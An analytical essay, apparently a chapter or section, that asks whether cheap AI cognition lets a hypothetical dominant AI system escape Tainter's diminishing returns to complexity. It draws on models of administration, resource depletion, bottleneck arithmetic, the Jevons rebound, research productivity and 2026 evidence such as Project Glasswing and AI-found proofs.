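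The other remedy is to let people change roles at random. Suppose each of the N members switches between labour and administration with probability p in each round. If everyone had become an administrator, about pN of them would return to labour in the next round, while a shortfall can add only one administrator. The labour force can therefore recover if p is at least 1/N, which is 0.25% per round for a society of 400.

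However, "survival" here means only that output stays above zero. With p = 0.02, the society settled with slightly more than half its members in administration and produced about half the energy it needed. It would have been far better off with no administrators. Rates well below 1/N can shorten the society's life, because most members start as labourers and random switching therefore creates more administrators than it removes at first.

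Random switching works because it makes appointments reversible, though crudely. A society that dismissed administrators when they stopped being useful could stay near the peak.

### What if administrators cost almost nothing?

If software did the administrators' work, it might take much less labour away from production. The following variation illustrates this and is not a result from Schunck and colleagues. Suppose each administrator uses up only 1% of a labourer's work, so that N − 0.01A people still produce, and everything else in the model stays the same.

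| Administrators | Output at full cost | Output at 1% of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 | 420 | 468 |
| 100 | 383 | 517 |
| 200 | 259 | 534 |
| 300 | 126 | 535 |

The decline almost vanishes. Output peaks at about 275 administrators, and adding another 125 reduces it by only about 1 unit. But the gains still flatten. The first 40 administrators add 68 units, while the hundred between 200 and 300 add 1, because by then almost every labourer has an administrator. Even if administrators used no resources, output could not exceed 400^1.05, or about 540.

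Lower costs bring the society close to that ceiling without raising it. Better administrators would raise it, to about 728 with φ = 1.10. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, draw a similar distinction in a model of firms. More competent workers raise output per worker at every size of firm, but only better coordination increases the most productive size.

The appointment rule would also be much less dangerous if administrators used fewer resources. Peak output would be so far above the minimum that only about 1% of rounds would bring a shortfall. If the society still never dismissed anyone, its output would eventually fall back to 400, but only after roughly 200,000 rounds, when it had about 9,900 administrators. When administrators use the full amount of resources, output falls to 400 after about 140 rounds, with 82 administrators. Schunck and colleagues ran their simulations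 for at most 10,000 rounds, and a society whose administrators used fewer resources would look safe over that period.

This suggests that a dominant AI system could reach a ceiling instead of collapsing if its cognition takes few resources. The inference depends on the assumption that administration would need a hundredfold fewer resources overall, including any physical ones.

The inference also depends on the output equation. The 2024 version of the model uses E = R(L^a + cC^b), with a and b both 0.75 and c = 1.05, and scales R so that output still starts at 400. Schunck and colleagues calculate that output then peaks at 461 with about 22 administrators. If administrators cost 1% as much, output would rise to about 488 with 40 of them and then fall towards 420 as their number grew, a milder decline than at full cost.

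This decline is probably an artefact of the 2024 equation. Each group of labourers in it has its own diminishing returns, so splitting the workforce into two groups raises output even if administrators do nothing useful. With c = 1, administrators make nobody more productive, but 22 of them would still raise output from 400 to about 452. Output later falls because nearly everyone ends up in the same group again. The 2021 equation is easier to interpret because all of its gain comes from coordination.

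### What if the society can grow?

Schunck and colleagues keep the number of members fixed. But a growing organisation may need more administration per member, because the number of pairs who can interfere with each other grows with the square of its size.

Yang, Kempes and colleagues (2024), in *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?*, model this for systems ranging from bacteria to companies. They use "regulator" for anything whose main job is to manage interactions among the other parts, such as a manager in a company or a regulatory gene in a cell. If a system relies on regulators alone, the largest number of productive members it can support is

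f = 1 + bθ/(γρ)

Here b is what a member produces, θ is the number of harmful interactions that one regulator can prevent, and γ is the cost of a regulator. The symbol ρ, which was the density of ties above, is now half the probability that two members interact harmfully. In their example, a regulator costs half of what a member produces and can prevent 10 harmful interactions, and ρ is 0.1. The limit is then about 200 members. At that size the system needs about 400 regulators, who use up everything the members produce.

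If each regulator used a hundredth of the resources, the limit would rise to about 20,000 members, each needing 200 regulators instead of two. Reducing the resources used per regulator therefore raises the limit proportionally but does not remove it.

Changing the system's structure has a larger effect. Yang and colleagues find that a system divided into compartments, such as a company's departments, needs regulators only in proportion to its size, because most pairs of members no longer interact. A dominant AI system could presumably divide its work the same way. This would help only if the work could be divided into parts that seldom affect one another, and compartments also have drawbacks.

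### A burden that grows with time

None of these models has been fitted to the record of a real state. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fit a different one to the territory of 14 empires, including the British, the Mongol and the Mughal. Their equation is

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt))

where x is the empire's territory as a share of its maximum, t is time measured from the peak, r is the rate at which the empire expands, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. Before the peak, the term in brackets is positive and the empire expands. Afterwards it is negative, and the empire shrinks faster and faster. They call the burden the "chronophage", or time-eater.

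The most direct evidence comes from Britain, whose Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or about 5 to 7% a year. The model best fits the rise and fall of British territory when the administration grows by 7% a year. More than half of the new posts came after 1938, when the empire was already shrinking.

The other evidence is less convincing. The researchers measure the Qing dynasty's burden by government spending, which rose mainly because of rebellions, and Nazi Germany's by the square root of national output. Choosing a different measure for each empire makes a match easier to find. They also smoothed out some sudden losses, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, because they think these reflect how the data were recorded. But that loss was real, since Brazil became independent in 1822. A flexible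 curve with one peak will fit many empires that rose and fell, whatever the cause.

The model does not cover Rome or Byzantium, two of Tainter's three main cases. Roman and colleagues exclude Rome because its administration grew with its territory and it stayed near its greatest size for a long time. They exclude Byzantium because it repeatedly reorganised itself. These grounds are reasonable, but they mean that the law of decline applies only to states that did not adapt.

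As in Schunck's model, the decline is built into the assumptions. The burden depends only on time, so it keeps growing even while the empire shrinks, and nothing the government does can reduce it.

The equation can still show how long the benefit of a single large saving would last. If the burden suddenly became a hundred times smaller, it would take ln(100)/α years to grow back, which is about 65 years at Britain's rate and about 300 at the Qing rate. If a dominant AI system faced a burden of this kind, a one-off fall in the cost of thinking would only postpone the peak. To avoid the peak, the cost would have to keep falling at least as fast as the burden grew.

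### What if the limit is the resource?

Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, offer a model in which cheap administration might not help at all. Its simplest version has two stocks, a natural resource S and an economy K that lives off it:

dS/dt = −pSK

dK/dt = pSK − dK

In the second equation, the first term is production, which depends on both stocks, and the second is depreciation. The economy grows only while pS is greater than d. Growth uses up the resource, and once S falls below d/p, the economy shrinks. If the resource does not renew itself, the economy eventually dies out.

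A larger version of the model adds pollution and a "bureaucracy", which includes the army, the nobility, the court and the priests. The bureaucracy helps production a little, but it also drains capital from the economy as resources run out, which makes the collapse more abrupt. Without the bureaucracy, the modeled economy still rises and falls. Administration that took no capital from the economy might therefore soften the collapse without preventing it.

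Reducing the number of workers needed for administration could even make a resource run out sooner. Suppose a mine holds 1,000 units of ore and an economy digs up 10 a year, so the ore lasts 100 years. If enough workers move from administration to mining to dig up 12 a year, the ore lasts only about 83 years. The economy is richer in the meantime but gains nothing in the long run, unless it uses the extra wealth to find a substitute.

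Bardi and colleagues think their results support Tainter, because their plot of production against the size of the bureaucracy resembles his curve. Unlike his curve, the plot eventually bends back on itself, so production does not return to its earlier level when the bureaucracy shrinks to an earlier size. They conclude that cutting bureaucracy during the decline does not restore prosperity.

A curve like Tainter's is not enough to show that returns to complexity diminished. The two-stock model has no separate bureaucracy, yet a plot of its production against the size of its economy has much the same shape. The model's economy produces less on the way down because the resource is depleted, and its organisation need not have become any less effective.

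The same doubt applies to their historical examples. They plot Rome's income in coin against the size of its army, and the result looks like Tainter's curve, but Rome's silver mines may have been running out at the time. They find a similar pattern in American whaling between 1820 and 1880, when bigger fleets eventually brought home less sperm oil, though the obvious explanation is that there were fewer whales.

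If a shortage of resources is the real limit, simplifying the government may not save a society. Byzantium recovered after it simplified, but it depended mainly on farmland, which renews itself if people look after it. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), which studies a related model of population and natural resources, finds that collapse is often unavoidable when damage to nature's ability to regenerate is permanent.

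Societies have more choice about whether they deplete renewable resources. Bardi and colleagues argue that societies destroy even these when they try to maximise what they extract, and that only intelligent, forward-looking control could prevent it. They did not model such control, and they think human societies have rarely, if ever, exercised it. A dominant AI system might be able to, since it could calculate how many whales to leave in the sea and would have no rivals to catch them first. But it would also have to value later catches enough to take less now, and it might not, however easily it could do the calculation.

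## Which costs remain when thinking is cheap?

Even if thinking cost nothing, running an economy would still require energy, materials and physical work, as well as enforcing decisions and waiting for their results. Cheaper thinking could therefore make complexity a few times cheaper, but it couldn't make complexity almost free unless AI also cut these other costs.

### The escape argument

The argument that AI could escape diminishing returns to complexity has three steps:

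1. Complexity costs a society mainly administration and analysis.
2. AI makes administration and analysis almost free.
3. The limit on useful complexity therefore recedes indefinitely.

Hardly anyone has made this argument in full as a reply to Tainter. The economist Eli Dourado comes closest, in a 2024 essay that Big Think republished. Dourado accepts most of Tainter's theory but doubts that it applies to innovation, because new tools can make discovery easier. Large language models, for example, may let smaller and less experienced teams achieve bigger breakthroughs. But Dourado makes this point about research only in passing, and proposes to avoid collapse by removing harmful complexity and finding new resources.

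Others deny that technology offers an escape from diminishing returns. The indi.ca blog post *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* uses Tainter's curve to argue that AI only adds complication to existing technology and makes civilisation more fragile. This argument is too hasty, because an invention can have more parts than what it replaces and still cost less to run. The host of the podcast Radio Free Beszel, summarising Tainter's views, says that technology is subject to the same diminishing returns and that only a new source of energy can "roll back the clock".

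Tainter may not have addressed the argument himself. Donald reports in *Why Complex Societies Collapse* that Tainter sees nothing special about today's world. Donald's summary of their conversation doesn't mention AI, and neither does the summary of a more recent interview, Urgent Futures' *When, How, & Why Complex Societies Collapse*.

The third step doesn't follow even if the first two are true. If administration were free, a well-informed government would add layers only until total benefit peaked, because any more would reduce it. To move that peak outwards, AI would have to organise things better as well as more cheaply.

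### What does complexity cost?

In practice, complexity has at least five kinds of costs, and cheap thinking affects them very differently. The first step of the argument leaves out these differences by treating complexity as mostly paperwork.

| Cost | Examples | Direct effect of cheap thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Drafting rules, assessing taxes, planning routes | Falls almost to nothing |
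| Energy and materials | Grain for an army, electricity, steel | Falls only as far as better planning cuts waste |
| Physical work | Digging canals, repairing power lines | Changes little until robots can do the work |
| Enforcement | Guarding a frontier, collecting from people who refuse to pay | Makes it cheaper to watch people but not to stop them |
| Waiting | Harvests, setting concrete, medical trials | Means fewer failed attempts, but each takes as long as before |

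Most of Rome's costs came from things other than thinking. Historians generally estimate that the army took more than half of the imperial budget, and better supply planning would not have reduced the amount of grain a legion ate. Byzantium's land grants to soldiers support the escape argument slightly more, because they saved administrative work. But they also made the soldiers responsible for feeding themselves, and analysis could not have done that work for them.

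Modern economies use far more mental work than Rome did, but wages and other payments to labour still make up only somewhat more than half of national income in most rich countries. That share also includes the pay of nurses, builders and drivers, whose work is partly physical. Sixty percent is therefore a high estimate of how much of the cost of complexity comes from thinking, and using it favours the escape argument.

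### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part matters. The same arithmetic applies to costs. If thinking makes up a share p of the total and becomes s times cheaper, the total becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 100, this is 1/(0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.46. If thinking were free, it would be 2.5, so s = 100 already gives nearly all of the possible saving.

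The next table divides the other 40% among the remaining costs. The shares are invented, and the last column is for a case where AI also runs robots that cut the costs of physical work and enforcement to a tenth.

| Cost | Before | Thinking 100 times cheaper | Robots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Energy and materials | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Physical work | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
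| Enforcement | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Waiting | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 40.6 | 22.6 |

After the first improvement, making thinking another hundred times cheaper would save less than 1 unit, while halving all other costs would save 20. With robots, the total cost falls by a factor of about 4.4, and energy and materials make up two thirds of what remains.

In the previous section, the model society's decline almost vanished when an administrator took up only 1% of a labourer's work. That assumed a hundredfold cut in all the labour an administrator requires. If only the labour for thinking were cut, and it made up 60% of the total, an administrator would still take up about 41% of a labourer's work. In the 2021 version of the model, output would then peak at about 464 with roughly 84 administrators, and fall back to its starting level of 400 at about 243. This is clearly better than the original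 society, where output peaked at 420 and was back to 400 with 82 administrators. But the decline returns, and a society that never dismissed administrators would eventually collapse.

### Can AI get round the bottleneck?

Thinking can often replace other things, a possibility that Amdahl's formula leaves out. A shipping company that forecasts the weather better burns less fuel, and a laboratory that simulates a chemical before making it runs fewer experiments.

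In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". This means how much more a little extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. Amodei lists five things that can limit these returns: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, problems that are chaotic or otherwise intractable, laws and habits that restrict what people may do, and the laws of physics. For example, more intelligence does not make cells divide faster, and particle physicists with good theories still need data from accelerators.

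Amodei expects these limits to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds ways round them, although some never disappear. A better experiment can yield more from each month of waiting, and a new method of measurement can supply missing data. For biology and medicine, Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. That is a speed-up of about ten times from systems that Amodei imagines working as millions of fast copies, so even in this optimistic forecast, progress increases far less than the amount of thinking available.

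Growth economists call the same problem one of weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may be limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy that increasingly automates its production and research. Growth in the model speeds up only gradually, because output still depends on tasks done by human workers, who improve slowly.

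Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily an economy can replace one input with another that has become cheaper. At σ = 0 it must use inputs in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's formula assumes. If thinking starts at 60% of cost, a standard economic formula gives the cost after it becomes 100 times cheaper, as a share of the original:

(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

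| Ease of substitution | Total saving if thinking is 100 times cheaper | Total saving if thinking is free |
|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Limited (σ = 0.5) | 4.7 times | 6.25 times |
| Moderate (σ = 1) | 16 times | No limit |

(At σ = 1 the formula takes its limiting value, 0.01^0.6.) The escape argument therefore works only if σ is at least 1 and stays there however little of the other inputs remains. That is hard to believe for an economy as a whole. Planning can halve the fuel a fleet of ships burns, and perhaps halve it again, but the last tonne is much harder to replace than the first.

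The best reply is that AI can change the process instead of thinking harder within it. It might design robots to repair the power lines, or a material that doesn't need steel. A dominant AI system would have an advantage, since it could redesign the ship, the port and the factory together without persuading three separate owners. This is an inference. Jones and Tonetti's model already allows for much of this kind of change, since it has machines take over tasks from people. Each success also makes the remaining slow steps a larger share of the total.

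### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives software companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find security flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of these in a public ledger, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 it had withdrawn. Of the remaining 5,276, the ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Another 4,866 were waiting for the maintainers, the developers, often volunteers, who look after each open-source project.

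VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes, so the gap between findings and fixes was widening. Some maintainers had earlier asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, which put the average time to fix a serious flaw at about two weeks.

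These figures overstate the bottleneck. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Anthropic reported earlier in the project that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Those companies own their code and pay people to repair it. A dominant AI system would be in a similar position, since the same organisation would find and fix the flaws.

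Much of the delay also came from people still doing some of the thinking themselves instead of handing it over to a machine. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company's staff had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand. A system that trusted its own judgement could skip the review, but it would bear the consequences of its mistakes. According to Poireault, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. If those reports are typical, more than half the changes made by a system that changed its software after every report would be unnecessary, and each one could introduce a new fault.

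### arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal publication, has a similar problem with checking. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024, so its monthly volume took eight years to double. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and blames AI tools for part of the increase. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

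On 1 October arXiv began to limit how much each person could submit. According to Avasthi (2026), a scientist who objects to the policy, each person can submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. Avasthi complains that how much enters the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, instead of how much science people are doing. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that will give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools.

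The cap did not reduce total submissions at first. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each author does not prevent growth from new authors, or from people who used to submit one paper and now submit two.

AI had made papers easier to write, and arXiv's moderators had to do some of the extra work that the added volume created. Tainter makes a similar point about hierarchies, where the burden of complexity falls on people whom the decision-makers do not see. A dominant AI system would direct both the writers and the checkers, so it could consider the work of checking before it produced the papers. But one of its departments could still overload another if the first did not have to account for the second one's time.

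### Cheaper administration invites more of it

When something becomes cheaper, people tend to use more of it, sometimes so much more that their total spending rises. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The blog post *The Complexity Ratchet* describes the paradox as a common argument in discussions of AI and jobs, where it implies that cheaper AI will greatly increase demand for AI.

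The same could happen to administration. Suppose a government has 1,000 rules, each costing 60 a year in analysis and 40 in inspections, equipment and enforcement, for a total of 100,000. AI then cuts the analysis cost to 0.6, so each rule costs 40.6. If officials respond by writing more rules, spending returns to 100,000 at about 2,460 rules. Nearly all of that money then goes on inspections, equipment and enforcement, and even cheaper analysis would not reduce those costs.

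AI itself already shows a strong rebound. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the energy AI needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tenfold saving had applied to everything they did, they would have done at least 15 times as much work. Electricity use rose partly because people moved on to tasks that need more energy. Generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. By contrast, replacing every conventional web search in the world with a simple AI query would use less than 1% of data centres' electricity.

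It often makes sense to use more of something when it becomes cheaper, as the five-layer state did when it added its fourth layer once a layer cost only 4. But the state is then further along the curve, where each added layer yields less, and it has come to depend on the low cost.

### Is cheap cognition an energy subsidy?

Rome's energy subsidies were mostly plunder, which could be very large but arrived only once. For example, Dourado's Big Think essay notes that Rome's state budget doubled when it annexed the kingdom of Pergamon around 130 BC.

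The savings from cheap cognition can last, because a better algorithm does not run out as treasure does. But cheap cognition fits Tainter's definition of an energy subsidy poorly, because it supplies no energy and every use of it takes some. Dourado reads Tainter as saying that a new technological capability can also postpone collapse for a time, and cheap cognition would clearly count as one.

So far AI has mainly added to demand for energy. The IEA projects that data centres, which also do much work unrelated to AI, will roughly double their electricity use from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. That is growth of about 14% a year. If it continued after 2030, data centres would use as much electricity by about 2056 as the whole world is projected to use in 2030. The IEA does not forecast this, and equipment shortages would probably slow growth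 long before then.

The shortages are mostly physical. The IEA expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Slow grid connections have led American developers to plan their own gas plants, and to supply a data centre reliably, these plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

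AI could also save energy elsewhere. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if obstacles to adoption were removed. That is about 3% of the world's final energy consumption and nearly four times what data centres are expected to use in 2030. However, the agency estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which might cancel the saving. That would fit Tainter's argument that conservation alone cannot make a society sustainable and that solving future problems will require continued high energy use.

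AI might still provide a true energy subsidy by helping people build new sources of power. Dourado thinks solar panels, batteries, geothermal wells and nuclear reactors could already supply far more energy than people use now, and that the main obstacle is the accumulated complexity of environmental review and nuclear regulation. A dominant AI system could presumably shorten such procedures, although it would have reason to keep those that prevent accidents. New power stations would still take years to build.

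Until then, a system that had expanded because thinking was cheap would depend on the electricity and chips that kept it cheap. Suppose the five-layer state added its fourth layer when each layer cost 4, and a shortage then pushes the cost back to 12. Its surplus falls from 84 to 52, too little to survive a shock of 55. With three layers, its surplus would have been 59. It could save itself by dropping the fourth layer, but only before the shock came.

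## Do problems get harder faster than thinking gets cheaper?

Thinking is currently getting cheaper much faster than problems are getting harder. But a one-time drop in the cost of thinking, however large, would speed up discovery only temporarily. The cost would have to keep falling to sustain the faster pace. Fields that need experiments would gain much less from cheaper thinking than mathematics has.

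Tainter's curve flattens partly because people use the easiest solutions first, and lower costs do not change this. Apart from farming and mining, his main evidence comes from education, patents and medicine.

### Schools, patents and hospitals

Besides the Soviet figures on schooling, Tainter cites American ones from the economist Fritz Machlup. In 1957–58, caring for pre-school children cost the United States $886 million for each year of age, mostly in income that parents gave up. A year of school cost about $2.6 billion per age group, and a year of college, which only a third of those eligible attended, cost about $3.2 billion. A college year therefore cost nearly eleven times as much per person as a pre-school year. Tainter argues that the return on education spending, measured by the specialised expertise it produced, fell from 1900 to 1960.

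Advanced education is expensive, but these costs don't show that it is a poor investment, because they leave out what graduates go on to achieve. They are also weak evidence about AI, because a company can train a model once and copy it. The last and most specialised stage of training then costs almost nothing per copy.

Tainter's figures for patents compare US applications with research inputs between 1942 and 1958, a short period that begins during the Second World War, and he acknowledges that patents are a controversial measure. *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter, 2010) returned to the question, using US Patent and Trademark Office records to examine patents per inventor. A companion paper, *Productivity of Invention* (Lobo, Tainter and Strumsky), concluded that the usual optimism about future innovation "may be unwarranted".

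Patents per inventor can fall simply because teams grow. If each team files one patent, inventors working in pairs produce half a patent each, and inventors working in threes produce a third. This is a real decline in productivity if the patents are equally useful, but not if the larger teams make better inventions, and patent counts alone don't show which is the case.

Tainter considers medicine better evidence because its benefits are easier to measure. But life expectancy rose between 1930 and 1982, so his index for US health care fell by nearly 60% only because spending rose. Some of that spending relieved pain or restored movement without lengthening anyone's life, so it only lowered the index.

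### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides much stronger evidence. It defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Their 2017 working-paper version gives more detail:

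| Field | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | Falls about 6.8% a year |
| Crop yields (corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat) | Falls about 5% a year |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | Falls at a similar rate to crop yields |
| Individual US firms | Falls about 10% a year on average, and falls in over 85% of firms |
| US economy as a whole | Falls about 5.1% a year, or 41-fold since the 1930s |

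The last row shows that research productivity falls for the whole economy as well as for each product. Inventing new product lines, as when electric power followed steam, therefore hasn't made up for the decline within existing ones.

The national figure may still overstate how much harder ideas have become to find. The economists estimate effort by dividing spending on "intellectual property products", which include films and music as well as research, by the earnings of highly educated men. By this measure, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. The rate of progress has fallen by less than half, so nearly all of the 41-fold decline in research productivity comes from the growth in effort. If many of the extra researchers repeat one another's work, adding them would lower research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find.

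A second problem is that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages. Doubling the density of a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but after 20 doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors as the first. Each researcher therefore adds over 50,000 times as many transistors as one did then. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Percentages are a better measure than absolute amounts only if a society's problems grow along with its economy.

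Part of the decline may also be a human problem that AI could avoid. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams, and argued that researchers must learn more and more before they can add anything new. Copies of an AI system could share what one of them had learned. That would shorten the training, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder because earlier researchers made the easy ones.

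### The growth equation

Many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of progress. The evidence contradicts this, so growth economists often use an equation that also includes the stock of ideas people have already found:

g = αS^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy, g is the rate at which A grows, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if doubling research effort doubles g, and less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A grows.

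Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that US research productivity halves every 13 years. If λ is 1, effort must grow by ln(2)/13, or about 5.3% a year, to keep progress steady. At that rate it grows 14-fold in 50 years and about 200-fold in a century. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same research, argues that harder ideas do not by themselves imply stagnation, and the equation supports this as long as effort keeps growing. The number of human researchers cannot grow 200-fold every century, but machines might be able to supply that much additional effort.

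The 13-year halving time depends on the rate of progress, however, because in the equation ideas get harder to find as people make discoveries. If progress were twice as fast, research productivity would halve every six and a half years.

### What would a hundredfold saving buy?

Suppose AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 100, and effort then stays at the new level. With λ = 1 and the 13-year halving time as the starting point, the equation gives a pace of 100/(1 + 5.33t) times the old one after t years. (This is an illustration, not a forecast from any of the sources.)

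| Years after the jump | Pace of progress (old pace = 1) | Total progress, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 16 | 35 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 62 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 75 |
| 19 | 1.0 | 87 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 95 |

This society makes 87 years' worth of progress in 19 years. By then it is progressing no faster than before the jump, despite still putting in 100 times the effort, and it continues to slow down afterwards. A society that started at the old level of effort and raised it by 5.3% every year would catch up after about 120 years.

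Progress in this example slows but never stops. If the equation holds, running out of easy ideas could slow a dominant AI system's growth, but it would not impose a ceiling or cause collapse. Collapse would require something more, such as problems that get worse unless new solutions keep arriving. In farming, for example, pests adapt, so plant breeders must keep finding resistant varieties just to maintain the harvest.

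### How fast is AI research effort growing?

How much work AI can do depends on the available computing power and how efficiently software uses it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the same performance needs about a sixth of the computing power a year later.

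If both gains apply fully to research, they multiply to 15-fold a year. One year of that growth would equal the increase in research effort that the US economy needs over about 50 years to keep its progress steady. The true figure is lower, because much of the new computing power goes to other uses and making a model more efficient to train may not make it more efficient to run. But once machines did most of the research, even a small fraction of this growth would exceed the 5.3% a year needed for steady progress.

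Efficiency seems to have contributed more than hardware. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders usually estimated. Relying more on algorithms favours the view that AI can escape diminishing returns, because using a better algorithm doesn't require building a power station. But Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

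Hardware growth has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Eventually, hardware cannot grow much faster than people or robots can build power plants and chip factories. In the equation, the long-run pace of progress is proportional to the growth rate of effort, not to its level. If efficiency stopped improving and effort grew by 14% a year, the rate the IEA projects for data centres' electricity use, progress would settle at about two and a half times the old pace. If effort grew by only 3% a year, progress would settle at little more than half the old pace, even though thinking would still cost very little by today's standards.

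Efficiency may keep improving, but whether it can do so on a fixed stock of hardware depends on how quickly ideas in AI research itself get harder to find.

### What do the 2026 proofs show?

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a field can look exhausted when it only needs more thought. Within a few months, AI solved several problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the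 proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) describes solutions in November to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

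The missing step in each of these results was an argument that nobody had thought of, and none of them needed a new instrument or measurement. How hard a problem is therefore depends partly on who is trying to solve it. A historian who saw progress slow in one of these fields before 2026 could easily have concluded that few ideas were left to find, when the field was short of the thinking needed to find them.

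The proofs do not show that mathematics is free of diminishing returns. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours. Nobody knows whether an agent does as much in an hour as a mathematician, but if it does, that is about 440 years of full-time work on one problem. The growth equation also predicts a burst of results after a sudden jump in effort. If returns are diminishing, the computing power needed for a result of similar importance should rise over the next few years, but the proofs are too recent to tell whether it will.

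People may also have supplied some of the ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge's own proof, which solves a version of the problem without an outside force, also relied heavily on AI, so the dispute is more about who deserves credit than whether AI helped.

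Tainter's curve measures benefits rather than difficulty, and the practical value of these results is harder to judge. Companies could already solve very large linear programming problems quickly before anyone found the kind of algorithm Huiberts describes. Aaronson wrote in November that an AI-assisted paper on quantum proofs would have been a top result of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared. When major theorems appear every week, each new one probably matters less.

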